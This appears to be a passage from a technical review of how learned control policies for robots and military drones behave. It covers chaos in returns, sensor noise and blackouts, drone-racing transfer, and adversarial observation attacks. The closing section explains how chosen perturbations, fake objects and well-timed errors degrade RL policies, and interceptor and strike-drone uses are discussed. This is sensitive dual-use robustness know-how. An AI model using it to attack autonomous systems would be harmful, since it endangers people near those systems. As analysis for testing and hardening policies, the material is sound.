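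In one test, Young and Pugeault ran a soft actor-critic policy on the walker from starting positions that differed only in the angle of the torso, which they changed by 0.0005 degrees in either direction. The runs looked alike for about 50 steps and then diverged, and their total rewards varied considerably.

### Good averages and jagged returns

These policies had good average scores, but an average can hide a few starting states that lead to a fall. Young and Pugeault reported the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs. If a walker scores 960 in 95% of its runs and 200 in the rest, its ordinary mean is 922, but its interquartile mean is 960.

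To examine individual runs instead of the average, they shifted the walker's starting state in one fixed direction by varying amounts and recorded the total reward each time. The reward jumped up and down as the shift grew, so a slightly larger shift could produce a much better or much worse run.

Wang and colleagues worked out when such jaggedness can continue at every scale. A difference in state grows by a factor of e^λ per step, while the discount factor γ reduces the weight of each later reward. If λ is less than −ln γ, the discount outweighs the growth, and a small change in the starting state changes the return, the discounted sum of rewards, by at most a proportionate amount. The return can become a fractal function of the starting state when:

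λ > −ln γ

The graph of a fractal function stays jagged at any magnification. With γ = 0.99, the value Young and Pugeault used, the threshold is about 0.01. Dreamer V3's exponents exceeded it on all seven tasks.

Wang and colleagues also proved that, above the threshold, a small difference d₀ in the starting state changes the return by at most a constant times d₀^α, where α = −ln γ/λ. For Dreamer V3's walking robot, λ is 0.161 and α is about 0.06, so making the initial difference 10,000 times smaller would reduce this limit by a factor of only 1.8. A more accurate sensor may still help in a particular case, but the theorem gives little assurance that it will.

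The same condition applies to small changes in a policy's weights, which helps explain why training can be erratic. On the acrobot, a two-link arm known for chaotic motion, Wang and colleagues found that the return became rougher as they raised the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.99, the return had no slope that a training algorithm could follow. The return was smooth for an inverted pendulum, which they chose as a non-chaotic comparison.

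The theorem concerns tasks that go on forever. Over a fixed number of steps with smooth physics, the return is smooth, so a real flight does not have a truly fractal return. But the return can change so steeply with the starting state that no practical sensor could distinguish a good starting state from a bad one. This also depends on the reward, because if the reward were the same in every state, the return would be flat no matter how chaotic the motion.

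### Training policies to be less chaotic

Young and Pugeault tried to reduce the chaos by changing how Dreamer V3 trains. Dreamer V3 learns a model that predicts the result of each action. The predictions are partly random, so running the model several times from the same starting point gives several possible futures. Young and Pugeault generated three at a time and penalised the spread between them, which pushed the policy towards actions whose consequences the model could predict consistently. The table gives their average results, with rewards out of a possible 1,000.

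| Task | Exponent, standard | Exponent, with penalty | Reward, standard | Reward, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 870 | 881 |
| Pole balancing | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 979 | 971 |
| Pole swing-up | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker standing | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker walking | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker running | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 646 | 698 |
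| Cheetah running | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 738 | 675 |

The exponent fell on six tasks and rose on pole swing-up. It became negative only for the point mass, so the other policies remained chaotic. Cheetah's reward fell by about 8%. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, because each task had only three training seeds. The penalty improved performance on four of the six tasks that Young and Pugeault also tested with noisy observations. But it depends on the accuracy of the learned model, and simulating more futures for a better estimate would take more computing.

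A later method from the same researchers had a larger effect. In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) trace much of the chaos to rewards that leave parts of the state unconstrained. The reward for a walking humanoid, for example, depends only on the height, angle and speed of the torso. The limbs can move in many ways for the same score, so training does not teach the policy to bring them back to one pattern.

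Their remedy is to run a trained policy from 128 starting states, keep the run with the highest total reward as a reference, and retrain the policy to follow it. The retraining reward depends on how close every part of the observation is to the next point on the reference. For soft actor-critic on the walking humanoid, this reduced the exponent from 0.192 to 0.003, and the task reward rose slightly, from 920 to 940. The unmodified policy's unstable motion had often made the robot fall.

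The results were weaker for proximal policy optimisation. Young and Pugeault report a roughly tenfold reduction for both algorithms, but their figures for proximal policy optimisation show at most a threefold reduction, and the walker's exponent on the walking task rose from 0.046 to 0.053. The humanoid policies trained with this algorithm had low exponents even before retraining, but they also scored below 100 out of 1,000. A low exponent means little without a measure of performance, because a robot that fails in the same way every time is also predictable.

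An interceptor would be harder to train this way because its target moves differently each time, so no single reference path suits every flight. Young and Pugeault also warn that the method may work poorly far from the reference or when the observation leaves out important parts of the state.

### From walking robots to drones

No public study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured a Lyapunov exponent for a quadrotor or air-combat policy, and there are good reasons not to use the walking robot's exponent instead. A walking robot's feet repeatedly strike the ground, and a tiny difference can determine whether a foot lands or slips. *VisFly-Lab* (2026), a paper on a simulator for training quadrotors, notes that a quadrotor's dynamics can be the smoothest of any robot's when it touches nothing. Soft actor-critic and TD3 were also stable on the point-mass task, whose reward constrains position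 much as a reward for hovering at a fixed point does.

Flight experiments also suggest that learned controllers can damp differences. In *RAPTOR* (2025), a quadrotor whose controller had learned by imitating other policies flew five consecutive loops along almost the same path. It also recovered after someone poked it hard enough to tilt it by more than 90 degrees. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a real quadrotor reached a stable hover whether it started upright or upside down. A conventional low-level controller underneath the learned policy helped by correcting for part of the mismatch between the simulator and the real drone.

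*Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) describes 1,000 simulated runs of a fixed-wing aircraft with random initial airspeeds, angles and rotation rates. The middle half of the runs converged on the commanded motion well before ten seconds, and the middle 90% did so shortly afterwards. The controller combined a learned policy with a conventional one, so the result cannot be credited to learning alone. All these tests also began with large differences and measured recovery, whereas a Lyapunov measurement would track tiny differences.

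Training, however, provides weak evidence that small differences may not always die out. *Back to Newton's Laws* (2024) trained drones to fly by camera, calculating how a change at one step would affect results many steps later. The calculated effects grew out of control, and giving distant effects less weight fixed this. This evidence is weak because large effects in a training calculation do not mean that the finished policy's flights diverge.

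Tactical choices can amplify small differences even when the flight controller is stable. In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) studied a simulated car approaching an obstacle in the middle of a road. Under their policy, the car passed the obstacle on opposite sides depending on whether it started one centimetre to the left or right of the centre. Policies that changed the steering smoothly with position also steered the car left from the left and right from the right, but near the centre they averaged the two and steered it almost straight ahead, towards the obstacle.

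Zou and colleagues proved that, in some layouts, no smooth policy can be safe from every starting position. As the starting point moves gradually from left to right, a smooth policy's path shifts gradually too, and from somewhere in between it crosses the obstacle, so a safe policy must switch abruptly between paths. In their experiment with a real wheeled robot, the robot hit the obstacle from a central start under a smooth policy but avoided it under one that could switch. The dangerous starting positions in the simulation covered less than a centimetre, so random tests would rarely find them.

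A drone can sometimes avoid this problem by climbing over the obstacle, so the argument applies more directly to drones that must stay low or fly between tall buildings. The argument also applies to timing. In another simulated task, the car had to pass either ahead of or behind a crossing vehicle, and a drone crossing another aircraft's path faces a similar choice.

A Lyapunov exponent can miss such a switch. Suppose a stable controller has an exponent of −0.05 per step, which shrinks a one-metre gap between two flights to a centimetre in about 92 steps. If the drone then reaches a building 20 metres wide, the remaining centimetre may send the two flights around opposite sides, more than 20 metres apart. Afterwards, both may return to the same line. A test that tracks tiny differences from ordinary starting states would show only convergence, unless one of those states lay at the switching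 point.

*From Vision to Decision* (Wang, Sebastián and colleagues, 2026) reports such a switch in a real quadrotor. The drone started ten times from the same position, facing two equally placed targets. It flew straight until it was two metres from the targets' reference line, then turned left on some runs and right on others. The battery's charge and exact position under the frame varied between runs. The researchers had designed this controller by hand to delay its choice until the drone was closer to the targets. They also tested a reinforcement-learning policy in a simple simulation. It reached a target every time, but which target it favoured depended on the order in which the targets appeared in its observation. If a drone's tracker lists vehicles in the order it detects them, a difference of milliseconds in detection time could change such a policy's choice.

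Tactical decisions can also make a small difference grow over a whole battle. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa, 1991) reports chaotic behaviour in a simple combat model in which commanders sent reinforcements depending on how the battle was going. Giving one side more strength sometimes worsened its result. The model did not include drones or learning, but a policy that uses the current state of a fight to decide when to attack or retreat creates a similar feedback loop.

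### Unpredictable paths and unpredictable outcomes

A drone can take an unpredictable path to a predictable outcome. To measure this, Young and Pugeault calculated a separate exponent for the reward at each step. On the three simple tasks, Dreamer V3's states diverged but its rewards converged, because the system kept moving unpredictably within a region where every position scored well. On the four harder tasks, both states and rewards diverged.

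An interceptor that can turn either left or right and still catch its target would resemble the simple tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (2026) reports that a simulated interceptor remained effective when researchers widened the range of starting conditions and added target manoeuvres absent from its training. This is evidence of a stable outcome, but it doesn't show how much the interceptor's path varied.

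Two nearly identical flights can also have opposite outcomes when neither is chaotic. For example, if an interceptor's warhead works only within two metres of the target, it will work on a flight that passes at 1.9 metres but not on one that passes at 2.1 metres. A commander could not use a very small exponent to predict whether the next shot will hit.

An unpredictable path may be harmless for an interceptor flying alone, or even useful against an opponent. It is more dangerous when friendly aircraft nearby have to anticipate where the drone will go.

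A stable reward can also hide differences that matter. If a strike drone's reward counts any destroyed vehicle as a success, it gives the same score for a military truck and an ambulance. The reward exponent could then be negative even though a small sensor error changes who is killed. Testers therefore need to record the target and any other damage separately, instead of relying on the training reward.

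## How much do ordinary noise and sensor loss degrade a learned policy?

In the chaos experiments, researchers disturbed each run once, at the start, but a drone's sensors add a new error to every observation, and sometimes a sensor delivers nothing for seconds. How much this degrades a learned policy depends on the kind of error and on whether training included similar errors.

### Why disturbances differ in their effects

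A single measurement has three parts:

measurement = true value + bias + random error

Random error changes from one reading to the next. If the errors are independent, averaging n readings divides the standard deviation of the error by √n. Bias is the same in every reading, so averaging does not reduce it.

The drone in the earlier example turns left if its measured sideways offset is positive. Its true offset is 3 metres, and the measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 metres. A bias of −4 metres shifts the average reading to −1 metre, which is on the wrong side of zero.

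| Independent readings averaged | Wrong turns without bias | Wrong turns with bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 58% |
| 4 | 12% | 66% |
| 100 | Practically none | 98% |

Averaging readings from a biased sensor can make the drone turn the wrong way more consistently. Such a bias can come from deliberate spoofing or simply from a hard landing. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone whose camera sat on a flexible mount and pointed in a slightly different direction after each crash. The team flew the course with one of its safer policies, compared the gates' expected and actual positions in the images, and corrected the camera angle. This worked because the team knew the size and position of every gate. A drone over unfamiliar ground may have no such reference.

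Delay causes trouble even if every reading is accurate. Suppose a drone removes a tenth of its sideways offset x at each step, but acts on a reading that is 16 steps old:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 0.1xₜ₋₁₆

At 50 steps a second, the delay is about a third of a second. The drone keeps correcting an offset it has already removed, so it overshoots the line and swings further each time. If it removed half of the offset at each step, a delay of three steps, or 60 milliseconds, would be enough to make the swings grow. A policy that reacts sharply therefore tolerates less delay than a gentle one.

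In a dropout, individual readings go missing, and the drone's software usually fills the gap with the previous reading or a prediction. A blackout lasts longer, and the prediction gets worse with every step. A neural network has no built-in way to detect either failure. If the camera sends a black image, the network produces an action from it as it would from any other image.

Wind changes the effect of the drone's actions but leaves its observations correct. If a gust pushes the drone sideways, the displacement shows up in the next observation, and the policy can correct for it. The policy can't correct for a position bias this way, because the biased readings look normal.

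### Lidar noise and camera blackout in a maze

*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues, 2024) compared four algorithms under sensor failure. The algorithms controlled a simulated ground robot rather than a drone, and the robot had 50 steps to reach a goal in a maze ten metres square without hitting anything.

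Some policies used lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and also received the exact distance and direction of the goal. Others had only a camera. Each run had a square zone at a random place in the maze. Inside it, the lidar readings had random errors of up to five metres, or the camera image went completely black.

A noise zone seven metres wide, covering about half the maze, cut the success rate of lidar policies trained without noise from 87.2% to 51.4% with TD3 and from 83.0% to 35.2% with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The camera policies were more fragile. A blackout zone three metres wide, covering only 9% of the maze, cut the success rate of Dreamer V3, the best of the four algorithms, from 90.8% to 73.2%.

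The researchers then trained new policies in mazes with three-metre zones. The table compares success rates in a clean maze and a disturbed one, which had a seven-metre zone for lidar and a three-metre zone for the camera.

| Policy | Clean training, clean test | Clean training, disturbed test | Disturbed training, clean test | Disturbed training, disturbed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, lidar | 83.0% | 35.2% | 68.0% | 54.0% |
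| Dreamer V3, camera | 90.8% | 73.2% | 86.4% | 80.6% |
| TD3, camera | 88.8% | 68.4% | 82.4% | 73.2% |

Training with noise raised the lidar policy's success rate by about 19 percentage points in the disturbed maze but lowered it by 15 in the clean one. On success rate alone, the noise-trained policy is the better choice only if more than about 44% of runs will contain a large noise zone. TD3 with lidar performed worse at every noise level after training with noise.

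Policies trained with and without noise also failed in different ways, which success rates don't show. Wisniewski and colleagues plotted 100 runs of each PPO lidar policy with seven-metre zones. The policy trained without noise reached the goal 26 times, crashed 24 times and ran out of time the other 50 times, often because it barely moved inside the zone. The policy trained with noise reached the goal 49 times and crashed 51 times.

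The robot drove blind because its reward gave it nothing to lose by doing so. It lost 1/50 of a point per step, so using all 50 steps carried the same one-point penalty as a crash. A larger crash penalty would favour caution, but only some aircraft can stop and wait. A quadcopter with working motion sensors can try to hover until its camera recovers, while a fixed-wing drone has to keep flying.

In a simpler test, the researchers removed the obstacles and put a three-metre blackout zone around the goal. The camera policy trained by PPO without blackouts succeeded in 5 of 100 attempts, and the one trained with blackouts succeeded in 75. Inside the zone, the second policy moved in circles until it touched the goal. It would have had no way to avoid obstacles there.

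Memory should help in a blackout, because the robot could remember where it last saw the goal. The researchers tested this with a recurrent version of PPO, which has memory. After training with three-metre blackout zones, it succeeded in only 58.6% of runs with such zones, compared with 69.2% for PPO without memory. With lidar, it failed to learn the task. But Dreamer V3 is also recurrent and performed best with the camera, so recurrent PPO's poor results may reflect the difficulty of training that network more than a general weakness of memory. The researchers repeated the tests five times but describe no repeated training runs, so some of the differences between algorithms could also come from the training seed.

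### More noise, and more observations

Chandola, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) added sensor noise to a simulated drone in *Optimizing UAV Performance In Adverse Flying Conditions Using Reinforcement Learning*, a student research project at George Mason University. The mean reward was 6.5 at a noise level of 0.1, which they treat as the baseline. It fell to −64.6 at 0.3 and −154.1 at 0.5. The standard deviation rose from 107 to 137, so the flights also became less consistent. The spread was so wide that many flights at 0.3 probably scored better than many at 0.1.

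*Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat* (Tasbas, Sahin and Ure, 2023) tested observation stacking as a remedy for sensor noise. Stacking gives the policy its last few observations together as one input, which a network can use to smooth out random errors and estimate the opponent's motion. In the experiment, two simulated aircraft manoeuvred in a flat plane, and each policy scored points for staying 10 to 100 metres behind its opponent. Random errors affected the opponent's reported position and heading.

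| Position noise level | Best score with one observation | Best score with eight observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107.3 | 104.6 |
| 5 | 90.8 | 98.3 |
| 10 | 68.2 | 88.9 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 70.5 |
| 40 | 19.1 | 45.5 |

Stacking lowered the score by about 2.5% when there was almost no noise and more than doubled it at the highest noise level. It recovered only part of the loss, even though each policy had trained at the noise level shown. One reason is that an opponent keeps moving, so older readings give outdated positions and the network can't simply average the eight observations. All the errors had a mean of zero, and stacking would do little against a constant bias, which would look the same in every observation.

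Tasbas and colleagues describe the noise level as a variance in some places and a standard deviation in others. Level 20 could therefore mean a typical error of 4.5 metres or 20 metres along each axis. For an opponent 50 metres away, the direction error would be about 5 degrees or 22 degrees, respectively. Stacking helps whichever reading is right, but nobody could use these levels to predict how the policy would perform with a particular radar.

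### An interceptor with a realistic camera

Capelle's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Beyond Proportional Navigation* (2025), modelled a sensor in more detail. The simulated interceptor, a small quadcopter, started 25 to 35 metres from its target and had ten seconds to come within 30 centimetres. The policy commanded the four motors directly. Capelle compared the policy with proportional navigation, the fixed steering rule that the Sandia pursuers used.

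The interceptor carried a stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing two images. At one resolution, the typical distance error in metres at a range of Z metres was:

error(Z) = 0.00966 × e^(0.2106Z)

This gives an error of about 8 centimetres at 10 metres and 1.9 metres at 25 metres. An interceptor can therefore improve its observations by getting closer, but it loses them if it turns so that the target leaves the camera's view. Sharper images reduced the error at long range, but the camera then delivered fewer of them per second.

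With perfect information, proportional navigation intercepted 99.6% of targets in an average of 1.53 seconds, and the learned policy intercepted 99.4% in 2.18 seconds. Capelle then trained policies with the camera's limits included.

| Camera setting | Proportional navigation | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| 1280 × 720, up to 60 images a second | 65.5% | 95.0% |
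| 1920 × 1080, up to 30 images a second | 63.6% | 95.6% |
| 2208 × 1242, up to 15 images a second | 44.9% | 96.0% |

At the lowest of the three resolutions, the learned policy first closed the distance, then began its final approach when the measurements were better. It kept the target in view for 71% of the flight, compared with 53% for proportional navigation, a fixed rule that ignores where the camera points. Capelle found that the limited field of view did by far the most damage to the fixed rule. The comparison therefore favours a policy that trained with the camera over a rule designed without one. Capelle argues that changing the rule to account for the camera would be complex and hard to tune.

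Besides raw measurements, the policy received position and velocity estimates, with a figure for their uncertainty, from a Kalman filter, a standard program that combines noisy readings with a prediction of the target's motion. Other inputs gave the time since the last camera update and indicated whether distance readings were available. The policy could therefore tell a fresh reading from an old prediction, which the camera policies in the maze could not do directly. It also received three stacked observations, but Capelle did not test how much the stacking contributed.

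The thesis also measured the benefits and drawbacks of domain randomisation. The simulator changes its physics or noise between training runs, so the policy has to work across a range of conditions instead of exploiting one exact setting. Capelle trained policies on a drone with three-inch propellers while varying its physical properties by up to 30%, then tested them with perfect information on that drone and on a five-inch model.

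| Variation in training | Success on the three-inch drone | Average time | Success on the five-inch drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 2.18 s | 38.4% |
| ±10% | 99.6% | 2.12 s | 83.7% |
| ±20% | 99.9% | 2.33 s | 97.0% |
| ±30% | 100.0% | 2.63 s | 99.6% |

At ±30%, the policy flew the unfamiliar drone almost as well as the familiar one, but interceptions on the familiar drone took 21% longer. Capelle attributes this to more cautious approaches; a policy that has to work on many aircraft cannot rely on the full power of any one of them.

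All these flights were simulated. Capelle's model left out wind, sensor delay and errors in the interceptor's estimate of its own position, and it assumed that the software always recognised a target in view. The targets stayed still or moved at constant velocity or acceleration, and none tried to escape. The 95% success rate therefore applies to this model, and real interceptions could be considerably harder.

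### Disturbed actions

Training can also prepare a policy for forces that change what its commands do. Hsu, Meng and colleagues, in *REFORMA*, trained a simulated quadcopter to hover and to fly through a gate while a group of ten artificial opponents interfered with its commands. The command that reached the aircraft was:

command = (1 − α) × policy's action + α × opponent's action

During training, α varied between 0 and 0.012. A separate network estimated the strength of the disturbance and the drone's physical properties from the last 300 steps of flight. The comparison policy was trained with PPO and no opponents. Both kinds of training randomised the drone's mass, size, drag and other properties.

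The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Disturbance in the test | Hovering, ordinary training | Hovering, REFORMA | Gate, ordinary training | Gate, REFORMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Random noise on one part of the command | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| One part of the command replaced at random | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.70 |

REFORMA lost almost no performance in undisturbed flight, where the differences were much smaller than the spread between runs. Its advantage was largest under the most severe of these disturbances. But the 300-step history added little against ordinary noise. Under random noise, a version trained against a group of opponents but without a history network scored 0.80 for hovering and 0.84 at the gate, slightly better than REFORMA.

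Hsu and colleagues suggest that disturbed actions can stand in for both gusts and sensor noise. This is more convincing for gusts, because the policy in their tests still received the drone's true position after each disturbance. Its input therefore showed the disturbance's effect. A policy given a false position would lack that information.

### Drone racing and transfer to real aircraft

The best evidence that learned policies can cope with real sensors comes from drone racing, where a small error in estimated position can make a fast-moving drone hit a gate. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, the first autonomous drone to beat champion human pilots in head-to-head races. Swift carried all its sensors and computing on board.

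The researchers flew the drone around the track while recording two estimates of its position, one from its own sensors and one from a motion-capture system, a set of external cameras that tracks an object very accurately. The difference between the estimates showed where and how the onboard system failed. These errors were largely random, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that could generate similar ones. Differences between real and simulated motion were more repeatable, and a second model predicted them from the most similar recorded moments. The researchers then added both models to the simulator and trained the policy further.

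Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champions. It lost four races after a collision with the opponent, four after a collision with a gate, and two because it was slower. It took about 40 milliseconds to respond to its sensor readings, compared with an average of 220 milliseconds for expert pilots. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone travels 1.1 metres in 40 milliseconds and 6.1 metres in 220.

The noise models were fitted to one track, one aircraft and one set of sensors. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift's perception system could fail if the lighting differed from the lighting in training. The policy had not learned to recover from a crash, which human pilots can do if the drone still works.

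Bahnam and colleagues removed the need for motion capture. Their drone, MonoRace, used one camera and inertial sensors in an April 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi that allowed no external tracking. It flew two laps in 16.56 seconds, the fastest time, and won a knockout tournament against three human world champions. Crashes played a large part in the tournament win, and the organisers recorded no finishing time for any of the three human opponents, or for MonoRace in the final.

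The team trained several policies, varying most of the drone's simulated properties by 40 to 50%, although the fastest policy trained with as little as 15% variation in a few of them. In the fastest lap, measured forces and motor speeds sometimes fell outside the 30% range from the team's simulated tests, but the drone stayed stable. Faster policies were less reliable. The most reliable policy took about 23 seconds for two laps and succeeded in 38 of 43 flights. The team attributes most of the failures to development or hardware problems.

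The simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates poorly, because it left out the drone's errors in estimating its position from camera images. Guido de Croon, one of the researchers, told Live Science (*World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*) that the policy trained in a pure physics simulator and received an estimated state instead of images. MonoRace could tolerate corruption in half of its images and accelerometers that reached the limit of their range, but mainly because of the software that estimated its position, since the policy never had to interpret a damaged image.

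*SkyDreamer* (2025) describes a newer policy that maps processed camera images directly to motor commands. The images mark which pixels belong to a gate. These marks are often poor, and the errors reach the policy directly because there is no separate position estimate in between. The policy flew a real drone of the type used in Abu Dhabi through manoeuvres such as an inverted loop.

At the next championship, in January 2026, an AI drone from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi set the fastest autonomous lap, at 12.03 seconds, but narrowly lost a best-of-nine final to the human pilot MinChan Kim, according to the organisers' press release, ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). With the score at 4–4, the drone hit a gate and could not recover, according to Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة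 في أبوظبي*. A researcher on the team told the newspaper that unfamiliar lighting can affect the camera and that turbulence from another drone can disturb the sensors and cause a loss of control. In a separate race between four autonomous drones, only one completed the course. It is unclear from these accounts whether the drones used reinforcement learning, but their weaknesses resemble those Kaufmann and colleagues reported for Swift.

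Researchers are also making the races a fairer test. On average, Swift took off 120 milliseconds before its human opponents, partly because it reacted faster to the starting signal. In the real-world races in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers delayed each autonomous drone by a random 50 to 250 milliseconds to match human reaction times. *On Your Own* (2025) still lists reliable position estimates at extreme speed and transfer from simulation among the open problems.

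Learned policies have flown real drones at champion speed in races despite noise, delay and inaccurate physics. But the gates stay still, the teams know the layout and can practise on it, and nobody jams the sensors, so these results don't show that the policies would cope with combat.

The table lists the measured effects. Tasks and scoring systems differ between rows, so the sizes of the losses are not directly comparable.

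| Study | Platform | Disturbance | Loss of performance | Effect of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisniewski and colleagues | Simulated ground robot, PPO | Lidar noise in a seven-metre zone | Success fell from 83.0% to 35.2% | Training with noise raised it to 54.0%, but clean success fell to 68.0% |
| Wisniewski and colleagues | Simulated ground robot, Dreamer V3 | Camera blackout in a three-metre zone | Success fell from 90.8% to 73.2% | Training with blackouts raised it to 80.6%, but clean success fell to 86.4% |
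| Chandola and colleagues | Simulated drone | Sensor noise raised from 0.1 to 0.5 | Mean reward fell from 6.5 to −154.1 | No comparison with a remedy |
| Tasbas and colleagues | Simulated air combat | Position noise raised from level 1 to 20 | Score fell from 107.3 to 44.2 | Eight stacked observations raised it to 70.5, at a cost of 2.5% at level 1 |
| Capelle | Simulated interceptor | Camera noise, range, frame rate and field of view | Success was 95.0–96.0%, against 99.4% with perfect information | These policies had trained with the camera model; no untrained comparison |
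| Capelle | Simulated interceptor | Change to a larger drone | Success was 38.4%, against 99.4% on the original | Randomisation of ±30% raised it to 99.6%, but interceptions on the original took 21% longer |
| Hsu and colleagues | Simulated quadcopter at a gate | One part of the command replaced at random | Score fell from 0.87 to 0.39 | REFORMA raised it to 0.70, with no loss in undisturbed flight |
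| Kaufmann and colleagues | Real racing drone | Real sensor errors and aerodynamics | Four of 25 races lost after hitting a gate | Training included fitted noise models; Swift won 15 races |
| Bahnam and colleagues | Real racing drone | Real sensor errors and aerodynamics | Five of 43 flights failed with the most reliable policy | Training included wide randomisation; this policy was about seven seconds slower than the fastest |

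## Can an opponent find the inputs a policy handles worst?

An opponent who can influence a drone's observations can choose the error that does the most damage at that moment, whereas sensor noise does not depend on what the policy is about to do. Researchers call the opponent's chosen error an adversarial perturbation, which is a change to the observation, within a stated limit, chosen to make the policy do badly.

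### Why chosen errors do more harm than random ones

Suppose a policy multiplies each of 100 inputs by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and turns left if the total score is positive. Sensor noise adds an independent, normally distributed error to every input, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of e. Some errors raise the score and others lower it, so they largely cancel:

standard deviation of the score = √(100 × 0.1² × e²) = e

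An opponent who knows the weights can subtract e from every input with a positive weight and add e to every input with a negative one. All 100 errors then lower the score:

change in the score = 100 × 0.1 × e = 10e

If the correct score is 3e, random noise makes the drone turn the wrong way about once in 740 decisions. The opponent's chosen errors push the score to −7e, so the drone turns the wrong way every time.

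Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, start from the same linear case. A neural network is not linear overall, but it often behaves almost linearly over large regions, where errors with well-chosen signs also add up.

If a policy weights its n inputs equally, errors chosen by an opponent shift its score √n times as far as random errors of the same size typically do. The game-playing policies in Huang and colleagues' experiments received four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so the factor would be 168. For a drone policy with 24 inputs, it would be about five. Policies that act directly on camera images may therefore be more vulnerable to such errors than those that receive a few position and speed estimates.

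The gap between random and chosen errors widens over time. If the score sets the drone's turn rate, independent random errors over 50 decisions shift the sum of the commands by about 7e, while chosen errors shift it by 500e. A good policy would correct part of either shift, but a chaotic one might make it worse. Young and Pugeault argue that an attacker could exploit jagged returns by repeatedly adding small errors to steer a system towards its lowest-scoring paths.

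### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formally defined the problem in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process adds to the ordinary version a set B(s) of false observations that the opponent may present when the true state is s. For the interceptor, B(s) might contain every observation that places the target within five metres of its true position.

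The opponent changes only what the policy receives. The aircraft still moves from its true state, and the reward still depends on what really happens, so an interceptor that steers perfectly towards a false position scores a miss. For a fixed policy π, the expected return against the most damaging opponent satisfies:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The policy chooses its action a from the false observation ŝ, but the probability p of the next state s′ and the reward R depend on the true state s. With ordinary sensor noise, an average would replace the minimum. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes this problem from another also called robust reinforcement learning, in which the observations are correct but the physics changes for the worse.

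Zhang and colleagues proved that the best policy without memory may have to be random. In their three-state example, an opponent who misreports the states reduces the reward to zero for the policy that is optimal without interference. A policy that acts at random still earns some reward, because false observations don't affect how it chooses actions. In some cases no memoryless policy is best from every starting state, so a designer has to decide which starting states to prioritize.

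They also proved a limit on the damage. The loss of expected return is at most α times the largest change in action probabilities that any allowed false observation can cause, where:

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × the largest possible reward

At γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but the return can vary by only 200 times that reward. The theorem therefore gives no useful limit unless false observations change the action probabilities by less than about 1%. In practice, designers can use it to identify what to reduce during training.

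### From Atari games to simulated robots

Huang and colleagues trained policies for four Atari games with three algorithms, then added errors to the input images. They chose the errors using the network's gradient, which measures how its output responds to a small change in each input. In many cases, changing each pixel's brightness by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more.

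A change that small disappears when a computer stores the image in the usual 256 brightness levels, so an ordinary camera could not record it. An attacker would have to alter the numbers between the camera and the network. But Huang and colleagues also tried changing a few pixels by large amounts, which did even more damage. In Pong, one such change added a fake ball below the real one, and the policy lost the point.

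Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, compared random noise with errors chosen by an attacker in Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 had little effect, but the attacker's errors succeeded at far lower levels. Kos and Song also mapped the policy's choices around a single image and found many small regions where it chose different actions. Retraining with noise did not make the boundaries between these regions smoother.

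They also showed that timing matters. Disturbing every tenth image did little harm, but disturbing a similar number only when the policy predicted it would score soon was much more effective. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) reports a similar result in five Atari games, where well-timed attacks did as much damage as continuous ones with a quarter as many disturbances. In a separate test, attackers lured policies to a chosen state more than 70% of the time.

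Zhang and colleagues extended the comparison to simulated robots. The table shows the average total reward over 50 runs for policies trained with proximal policy optimisation. Random and chosen errors were limited to the same maximum size on each input.

| Robot | No added error | Random errors | Most damaging chosen errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Walker (two legs) | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
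| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |

Random errors reduced the reward by at most 8%, while chosen errors reduced it by 77% to 83%. The humanoid's reward rose slightly under random errors, probably by chance. A tester who tried only noise would have passed all three policies. One of the older attacks left the humanoid's reward at 5,495, so a tester who tried only that attack would also have passed the humanoid policy. Withstanding a weak attack is therefore little evidence that a policy will withstand a stronger one.

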